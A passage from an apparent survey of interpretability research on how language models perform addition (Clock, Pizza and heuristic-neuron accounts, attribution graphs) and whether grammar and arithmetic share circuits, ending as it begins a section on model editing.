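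The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which digit groups exist. The *Modular Arithmetic* study looked for all three groups in Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, just before the first digit of the answer. The hundreds group included 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer from layer 28 to the end. The tens group was large only in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units group. Computing the tens briefly would be enough to look ahead one digit.

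How Llama handles carries within a token is less clear. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan used probes and the logit lens on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and found that information became readable in a fixed order across the layers: first the layout of the sum, then digit sums and carries, then the result, and finally the token to write. The carry is therefore readable in the middle layers, but distributed alignment search had only limited success locating it in Llama 3.1.

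### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model may be able to add correctly without representing the carry as a separate step. One example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders cannot download. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature contributed to others and to the answer.

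For "36+59=", the graph has two main paths from the operands to the answer. On one, features for the approximate size of the operands lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the other, features for the last digits lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92 is 95. On this account, the approximate sum takes the place of carrying the 1, and it can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

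The last-digit feature is also active in text without a written sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year of publication, 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature affects the last digit and is not tied to the format of the prompt. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar reuse of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February, all in one forward pass.

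Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same approximate-size and last-digit features as before, but not the school method. The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

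An attribution graph describes the replacement network, which only approximates the model, and it does not show why the attention heads attend where they do. The two paths in Claude differ from the three digit groups in Llama, but the descriptions may overlap. For example, the *Modular Arithmetic* study found a neuron in Llama's hundreds group that responds to answers from 900 to 999, which gives a rough estimate of the answer's size.

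## Whether models add by an algorithm or by many heuristics

An algorithm for addition is a single procedure that applies the same steps to every pair of operands, as the school method does. A heuristic is a rule that covers only some sums and narrows down the answer without settling it, such as "an odd number plus an even number is odd". A model with enough heuristics could get most sums right if each one raised the logits of the answers that fit it. Three tests help to tell the two apart:

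- Coverage: an algorithm works on every input in its range, apart from slips in carrying out a step. Heuristics leave gaps where too few rules apply.
- Intermediate variables: an algorithm computes values that later steps use, such as a carry. Swapping such a value should change the answer to whatever the later steps would make of the new one.
- Unfamiliar inputs: an algorithm works on sums that were not in the training data. Heuristics work on a new sum only if it happens to fit patterns the model has learned.

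### A known algorithm in small networks

The clearest example of a learned algorithm comes from networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

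The network places each number a on several circles, at the angle wₖa with wₖ = 2πk/113, and combines two numbers with the trigonometric identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the αₖ are fitted constants. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high has a cosine of 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it. With k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99.

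This formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from rote memorisation to principled understanding during training. This change was more gradual than the accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues found that the network built most of the circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while it still failed on unseen sums, and that accuracy jumped as it shed its memorised answers. A network can therefore contain both an algorithm and memorised answers.

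Even this simple task has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure above the Clock algorithm, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. In a similar network with fixed, uniform attention, they found another procedure, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on a circle:

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

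All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to detect which pair of opposite "pizza slices" the average falls in. The logits become

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and the network's output then doesn't distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The circles together nearly pass the coverage test, although each fails it alone, because different circles fail on different sums.

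### The Clock account of language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose helix formula describes how GPT-J represents two-digit operands, propose that language models also add by the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 35, the model would add the angles on each circle and drop whole turns:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Angle of the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
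| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Units digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | About 62 |

The model has the coordinates of each point, not its angle, so it would need the identities above to add the angles. On the period-10 circle, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 is at (−1, 0). The cosine of the sum is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and the sine is (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95. This is the point at 72°, where numbers ending in 2 lie. The line in the helix would distinguish 62 from 162.

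According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. To measure how much this explains, they replaced parts of the model with what the account predicts. Twenty of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of all of them. When they limited 16 of those 20 heads to one job each, either moving the operands or passing on the sum, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect. With 1% of the MLP neurons intact and the rest set to their averages, GPT-J still solved 80% of the sums. When they replaced the inputs to those intact neurons with fitted waves of the four periods, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

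These results are good evidence that the neurons are periodic, but weaker evidence that the model adds angles. The fitted formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and includes waves in a + b, so it presupposes the sum. A model that represents every number as a helix would presumably represent the answer as one too, however it computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two operands. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia.

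### Heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and reached the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of six attention heads and the MLPs had a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition. In the second half of the layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation for operands from 0 to 300, most of the plots showed recognisable patterns:

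| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result has a given remainder | Both operands leave 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | Results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The operands are equal | Promotes 0 in subtraction |
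| Multiple results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly promote the answers that fit. For "226 − 68 =", for example, a neuron in layer 24 raises the logits of numbers between 150 and 180, including the right answer, 158. Others respond to a single operand and pass information to later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons automatically:

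1. They recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of operands. For patterns in the result, they multiplied it by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer.
2. They counted the sums that fit a given pattern. If there were 500, they took the 500 sums with the highest values for this neuron.
3. If at least 60% of those sums fit the pattern, the neuron got the label.

A neuron could get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator got at least one. The researchers had no correct labels to check against, so they estimated the errors by hand before choosing the 60% threshold.

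Two ablation tests checked whether the labelled neurons matter. The first set all the neurons with one label to zero. This lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit that label's pattern, and had less effect on other problems. The second test removed neurons with several labels that all fit the same problem. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

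The Pythia result held at every checkpoint tested, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons already in that set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, but they could only study sums that Pythia gets right, and the final model solves 30% of additions in this range.

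### From heuristic neurons to the absence of an algorithm

The argument that models add by heuristics can be set out as follows:

1. A small share of the MLP neurons produces the answer.
2. Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result.
3. Removing the neurons whose patterns fit a sum makes the model get that sum wrong.
4. The neurons contribute independently and do not work through a shared intermediate result.
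5. Therefore the model adds by heuristics and not by an algorithm.

Both sides accept the first premise. The second is only roughly true, because a neuron can keep its label even if 40% of the sums that activate it most strongly do not fit the pattern. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of their waves, the ablations do not replace a neuron's activity with what its label predicts, so they measure how much accuracy depends on the neurons but not how much of it the labels explain.

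The third premise is well supported, but it is not evidence against an algorithm. Removing one frequency from Nanda's network also causes errors, because the frequency is part of the algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues write on their project page that the ablations make another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. That is a fair conclusion about a separate mechanism working alongside the heuristic neurons, but these neurons may themselves carry out an algorithm.

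Nikankin and colleagues also point out that Llama 3 8B gets some sums wrong, which a true algorithm would not do. But their analysis does not show that the model lacked heuristics for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, though the neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. An algorithm working with noisy representations of numbers could fail in the same way.

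Research on multiplication gives some support to the view that models use heuristics. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) argues that models first learn easy shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, then add more complex ones, without ever learning the multiplication algorithm. This may not hold for addition, which takes fewer steps.

#### Ranges and remainders as an algorithm

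The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. A neuron for results from 55 to 64 and a neuron for results ending in 2 have only one answer in common, 62. If a model had neurons for every such range and every units digit, it could find any sum this way, much as the two paths in Claude's graph for 36 + 59 together give 95. The whole set of neurons would then be an algorithm, even though each one would look like a heuristic.

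The Chinese remainder theorem is an exact version of this idea. For example, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found an approximate version in small networks trained on modular addition. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two ways of doing this. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so they used few frequencies even when the modulus was large.

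Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that a full-sized language model does something similar. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. Each neuron in a cluster adds a vector in the same plane, and together the vectors point to the angle of the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 all point to 22.

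These neurons may also perform the step missing from the Clock account, the multiplication that its trigonometric identities require. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values that it computes from the residual stream. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. In plain sums, however, both values depend on both operands, and Feucht and colleagues did not show that the products follow the identities.

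Feucht and colleagues also tested for an intermediate variable, the 14 that Llama computes on the way from "six months after August" to February. When they moved it into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14 or sometimes 114. Such swaps gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. They gave different answers for 9 and 21, even though both numbers stand for September. The researchers had learned the relevant directions separately for months and for sums, so they had not trained the directions to transfer between the two.

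For small sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the fourth premise therefore appears to be false. The neurons jointly compute a sum that later layers convert into a number, a month or an hour, so "algorithm" is the better description. How widely the algorithm applies is less certain. When only the 28 neurons were left in the layer, most of the additional errors were on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times as large as normal to steer the model towards a different sum, which suggests that later layers also use other information. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

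### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

An algorithm for addition should also work however the sum is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each form and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

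In the later layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, these shared neurons were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them quickly destroyed that performance. The experiments left earlier layers and all attention heads intact. The result fits with Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, a simple route for the operands worked for plain sums but failed on word problems and code. The model seems to collect the operands in different ways and then add them with many of the same neurons.

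Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, not from the model using separate circuits. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shared neurons include the ones that write the answer, so copying their activations delivers the right answer whatever caused the error.

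The neurons' labels were less stable than the neurons themselves:

| Operator | Neurons with identical labels in all three forms | Average overlap of labels between two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |

An overlap of 1 would mean identical labels. Some of the differences may come from neurons close to the 60% threshold, which can gain or lose a label after a small change in activation. Still, there is stronger evidence that the same neurons take part in all three forms than that each neuron does the same thing in all three.

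The labels also don't settle whether models add by an algorithm or by many heuristics. For addition written in symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels describe the result rather than the operands. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 2 may be computing the units digit or reading it from a sum that earlier neurons have already computed.

### A test with unseen digit pairs

A training experiment could distinguish the two accounts. Researchers would remove from a model's training text every addition of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 5, but keep many other sums containing each digit. They would then ask the model for 27 + 35. A model that adds angles should answer 62 even without having trained on that pair of digits, because the angles for 7 and 5 (252° and 180°) add up to a full turn plus 72°, which is the angle for 2. A model that learns a separate pattern for each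 pair of digits should get the approximate size right but often get the units digit wrong. Removing sums at random would not be enough, because the model could still learn how 7 and 5 combine from a sum such as 47 + 15.

In models that are already trained, researchers could rotate one operand's point on the period-10 circle by 18°, half the distance between adjacent digits, just before the neurons that do the addition. If the model adds angles, the angle of the sum should also rotate by 18°, whatever the other operand is. If it uses separate patterns, the change should vary between pairs of operands. Feucht and colleagues steered the sum itself, which does not test how the model produces it. Rotating an operand this way could also distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because the strength of the answer depends on the difference between the operands only in the Pizza algorithm.

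## Whether grammar and arithmetic use separate parts of a model

In both agreement and addition, attention heads carry information to the last position, where MLP neurons raise the logit of the answer. A model could do this with the same heads and neurons for both tasks or with different ones. Two abilities are dissociated to the extent that a system can use one without the machinery of the other. Researchers test for dissociation in language models in three ways:

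- Overlap: do the circuits for the two abilities have many components or edges in common?
- Transfer: can the circuit for one ability perform the other's task?
- Selective damage: does ablating the components behind one ability impair it and spare the other? If this holds in both directions, it is a double dissociation.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

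These tests can disagree. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 100. Their IoU is 100/1,900, or about 5%, but removing the shared edges destroys both abilities if those edges are the only route to the last position. If the circuits instead share 900 edges, each could still fail at the other's task because it lacks 100 edges that the task requires.

### Evidence from people

Adults can calculate without an intact language system. As Kisako and colleagues summarise it, Varley and colleagues showed in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005) that patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, who had lost much of their grammar after brain damage, could still do arithmetic with hierarchical and recursive structure. Such patients may not be typical, however. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites many studies suggesting that a high proportion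 of people with aphasia have substantial difficulty with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* also reports a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after brain damage. But a single injury can damage two separate systems, so the patients who can still calculate are stronger evidence that language and arithmetic use separate systems than these correlations are that they share one.

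Brain scans provide some evidence that grammar and arithmetic interact in people. Nakai and Okanoya (2018), in *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, showed 20 Japanese students a sentence and an arithmetic expression in succession. Some pairs had the same structure, such as "the strong bear sleeps" and "3 × 4 + 8", where the first two parts combine before the third joins them. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with syntax, was lower when the second item repeated the structure of the first, whether the sentence or the expression came first. But the students did not respond faster when the structure repeated, and the whole-brain analysis used a lenient threshold with no correction for multiple comparisons.

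Earlier studies had also reported that solving an expression affects how people complete the next sentence. In *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, Tooley and Dawkins (2026) found no significant effect in three experiments with 108, 119 and 154 students. Two of the experiments closely followed the original design. The human evidence is therefore stronger for separate systems than for a shared system for structure.

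### Ten tasks in five models

Kisako and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models. They chose the tasks to separate the ability a prompt requires from the vocabulary it uses:

| Task | Example prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | The answer to 2 \* 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| Sums in words | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
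| Word problems | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day ... | 18 |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 \* 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three |
| Reverse spelling | The numerical formula for two times one plus three is | 2 \* 1 + 3 |
| Parsing expressions | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 \* 5 is | 2 \* 5 |
| Parsing sentences | The head word of the lowest constituent of the sentence 'many students study' is | students |
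| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Pronoun gender | Maria said that | she |
| Category names | Roses, and other | flower |

If vocabulary determines which circuit a model uses, the circuit for sums in digits should resemble the one for spelling out the same expressions. It should resemble the one for sums in words if ability determines the circuit instead.

For each task, the researchers used 500 pairs of prompts with different answers and scored every edge with EAP-IG, the gradient method used for agreement circuits. They kept the top 2.5% of edges as the circuit. To test transfer, they ran the circuit from task B on the prompts of task A. Edges in the circuit kept their normal values, and all other edges received their values from the partner prompt:

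F(A, B) = (m(A, only B's edges normal) − m(A's partner)) / (m(A) − m(A's partner))

This is the faithfulness formula, except that 0 now means the model behaves as it does on the partner prompt. If the two prompts give equal and opposite values of m, the model prefers the right answer only when the score is above 0.5.

The overlap between circuits was generally low. The exceptions were sums in digits with sums in words, and spelling out with its reverse. Transfer varied more. These are the scores for six of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, with the circuits in rows and the tasks they had to perform in columns:

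| Circuit from | Sums, digits | Sums, words | Spelling out | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
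| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuit for sums written in words does sums written in digits as well as the circuit for digits does. This fits the finding that many of the same neurons do addition in symbols, words and code. Neither arithmetic circuit works for grammatical agreement. These results support the view that which circuit a model uses depends more on the task than on the vocabulary.

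The spelling-out control is less clear. Spelling out involves no calculation, but its circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits, not far below the 0.60 that the circuit for those sums scores. Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling out requires fewer than 2.5% of edges, so a circuit of that size includes extra ones. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task that reached 0.85 on that task, spelling-out circuits transferred less and the separation between language and arithmetic remained. The general pattern was also similar with the top 5% of edges.

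#### The two parsing tasks

Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, so the two abilities seem most likely to share a mechanism for parsing. Kisako and colleagues built pairs of inputs that differ mainly in this structure. In one pair, the model should answer "students" for "many students study" and "study" for "students often study". An arithmetic pair is 6 + 2 \* 5 and 6 \* 2 + 5.

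The sentence-parsing and expression-parsing circuits failed at each other's tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the expression-parsing circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, and the sentence-parsing circuit scored 0.18 on expressions. In all five models, the sentence-parsing circuit was the worst of the ten at parsing expressions, below even the circuit for category names.

Part of that contrast arises because the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. For "2 \* 5", the model had to rank 2 above 6 but did not have to produce the rest. In Qwen3-8B, eight of the other nine circuits scored between 0.30 and 0.47 on parsing expressions, whatever task they were for. When Kisako and colleagues scored the full answer in that model, most of the language circuits did worse, but the pattern for sums in words changed little.

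The failed transfer is good evidence that these two tasks use different circuits, but weaker evidence about parsing in general. Asking for "the head word of the lowest constituent" tests whether a model can answer a question about grammar. A model can use a sentence's structure to predict the next word without using the circuits that answer such questions. Similarly, in garden-path experiments, models' answers about a sentence reveal little about which parse affects the text that follows.

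Models may also calculate without parsing expressions as a separate step. In Qwen3-8B, the expression-parsing circuit does no better on sums than the agreement circuit, and both score 0.24. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may compute several terms at once or use memorised patterns. If so, arithmetic may have no parsing step to share with grammar.

#### Agreement between models

The broad separation recurs across the five models, but the finer grouping of tasks varies. Kisako and colleagues grouped each model's circuits by how well they performed the ten tasks. They cut each grouping into two to six clusters and compared the clusters between models with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The averages over all pairs of models were between 0.45 and 0.63, but individual pairs ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Correlations between the complete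 groupings were 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma, but only 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama and the others.

The evidence on word problems is particularly uncertain. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scores 0.80 on word problems, which could mean that the model does the same calculation in both. But the five models answered only 11% to 37% of the word problems correctly, and a circuit can reproduce a model's preference between two numbers even if the model would give neither as its answer.

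### How much low overlap shows

Low overlap between grammar and arithmetic would mean more if grammar tasks overlapped heavily with one another. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether they do in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, with five functional tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included agreement and the plurals of invented words, and the functional ones included naming capital cities and choosing a later year. They required the circuit for each task to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

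| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues also found circuits for two tasks without ordinary language, plain sums (tested only in Llama-3 8B) and repeating a random token. The average IoU between these circuits and the formal ones was 0.09. Overlap is low between most pairs of tasks, including pairs within grammar, so this low figure does not by itself show that a model treats language and arithmetic as separate domains.

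Transfer is more informative because it gives more weight to edges that affect the answer more. The medians are all small, but grouping tasks by which circuits performed them best put all five formal tasks together. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from individual coordinates instead of edges. They suggest that the mechanisms for formal tasks have something in common, even though no single set of edges serves them all.

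Comparing activations is an even weaker test. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a linear classifier on the vector at the last token to distinguish ordinary text and factual questions from sums written in digits or words. It was 100% accurate in every layer after the embeddings. But a classifier also distinguished sums in digits from sums in words with 100% accuracy, and the same researchers later found that these two tasks have very similar circuits. A classifier can therefore perfectly separate two kinds of input even if the model processes them with a shared mechanism. The first classifier also classified every word problem as language, although word problems require arithmetic. In the 2025 paper, the researchers themselves call for interventions that damage only one ability.

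### Damaging one ability and sparing the other

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream) whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences. These units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

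Ablating these units destroyed the models' ability to produce coherent language. Given "The quick brown fox", Llama 3.1 8B continued with "of An O of An O of". With the same number of random units ablated instead, it still produced the familiar ending. Ablating even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

The damage was not selective, however. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it cannot do any task posed in words. They also looked for reasoning units, which respond more to hard arithmetic problems than to easy ones. Ablating these units lowered accuracy more on harder mathematics questions, as expected, in only three of ten models.

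Hanna and colleagues question whether the language units are specific to language. A few coordinates in a transformer have values up to 20 times as large as the others in their layer, and selecting units by differences in activation is likely to include them. Setting these coordinates to zero can break a model whatever they represent. The comparison with random units doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random sample would contain few of these large coordinates.

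*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for selective damage. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, including eight language tasks and 20 formal reasoning tasks, nine of which were arithmetic. For each task, they used attribution patching on minimal pairs of prompts to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. They then replaced these neurons' values with those from the partner prompt while the model performed each of the other tasks.

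| Neurons ablated | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |

This is a double dissociation, and it also held with mean and zero ablation. The result averages over formal reasoning tasks, which include logic and code as well as arithmetic, so the average for arithmetic alone could differ.

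Han and colleagues also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than tasks in different domains (12.9% against 3.0%). This result is less convincing for language and arithmetic, because the overlaps still separated language from everything else in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. The researchers use GPT-2 as a control to show that the finer division between kinds of reasoning depends on ability, but it also suggests that part of the division between language and reasoning comes from the prompts. The ablation results are harder to explain this way, because they measure how ablating each set of neurons affects accuracy.

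### The case for shared machinery

The transfer scores also contain evidence that grammar and arithmetic share influential edges. These are the scores in all five models that Kisako and colleagues tested:

| Model | Sum circuit on sums | Agreement circuit on sums | Category-name circuit on sums | Sum circuit on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
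| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

In four of the five models, the agreement circuit recovers 40% to 52% as much of the effect on sums as the sums' own circuit does. This suggests that the two circuits have something important in common. Kisako and colleagues similarly note that a small set of high-impact edges could support several tasks but add little to the IoU, their overlap score.

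The scores close to zero in the last column do not rule out shared edges either. An agreement circuit needs a complete path from the subject to the verb, so the sum circuit can contain most of that path and still score zero because it lacks one necessary attention head.

Hanna and colleagues identified a candidate for the shared part, an "MLP backbone". Every circuit they found included every MLP block, and the edges common to all the tasks mostly connected MLP blocks to each other, at all depths of the model. This backbone does not explain all the overlap, since removing it lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. Circuits can also share an MLP block without sharing neurons, because each block contains thousands of them.

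The strongest argument for shared machinery is that these methods can miss shared components. Like patching, gradient scores miss any component whose value is the same in both prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4.0 on every well-formed English prompt, and the model cannot process its input without that neuron. The neuron scores zero on both agreement and sums, so it appears in neither circuit. The transfer test also leaves it working, because the partner prompt supplies the same 4.0. Han and colleagues could ablate neurons in several ways, but they had already selected those neurons by this kind of score.

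This may be why the two ablation studies got such different results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which should select units that help with any readable text, and ablating those units stopped the models from doing any task posed in words. Han and colleagues compared sentences that differ in one detail, which selects neurons that help decide between particular answers, and ablating those neurons damaged one domain at a time. Both results make sense if a model uses shared machinery to read prompts but largely separate neurons to choose a verb and work out a sum.

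The shared part is more likely to be something general, such as moving information to the last position, than grammar. In three of the five models, including Llama and Qwen3-8B, the category-name circuit does sums better than the agreement circuit, even though naming the category of a rose has little to do with syntax.

The evidence therefore points most strongly to separation in the neurons that determine the answer and to sharing in the processing before them. Kisako and colleagues used only one discovery method. Hanna's and Han's teams add less independent support than they might, because both used related gradient scores on pairs of similar prompts. A method that also found components with the same value in both prompts could reveal much more overlap.

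## What counts as an edit, tested on grammar

An edit has to give the model one chosen new behaviour and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, whereas an ablation can be informative even if it only breaks something. Researchers devised the best-known editing methods for facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, but grammar gives a clearer test of whether the methods work.

### Steering, weight edits and restricted fine-tuning

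Researchers have three main ways to change what a model does:

- Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights as they are. The simplest form adds a direction v to the residual stream, h_new = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Clamping a feature, as in the garden-path experiments, is another form. A common choice for v, on which *SLAM* (2026) builds for linguistic structure, is the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text.
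- A weight edit adds a calculated change to selected parameters, W_new = W + ΔW, and lasts until someone changes them again.
- Restricted fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the new behaviour, but updates only chosen components and freezes the rest.

Steering and weight editing overlap. Setting a neuron's activation to zero on every run has the same effect as replacing its output vector with zeros in the weights. But steering can also apply to a single token, and the user can switch it off.

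### Reliability, generality and locality

An edit has to meet three standards:

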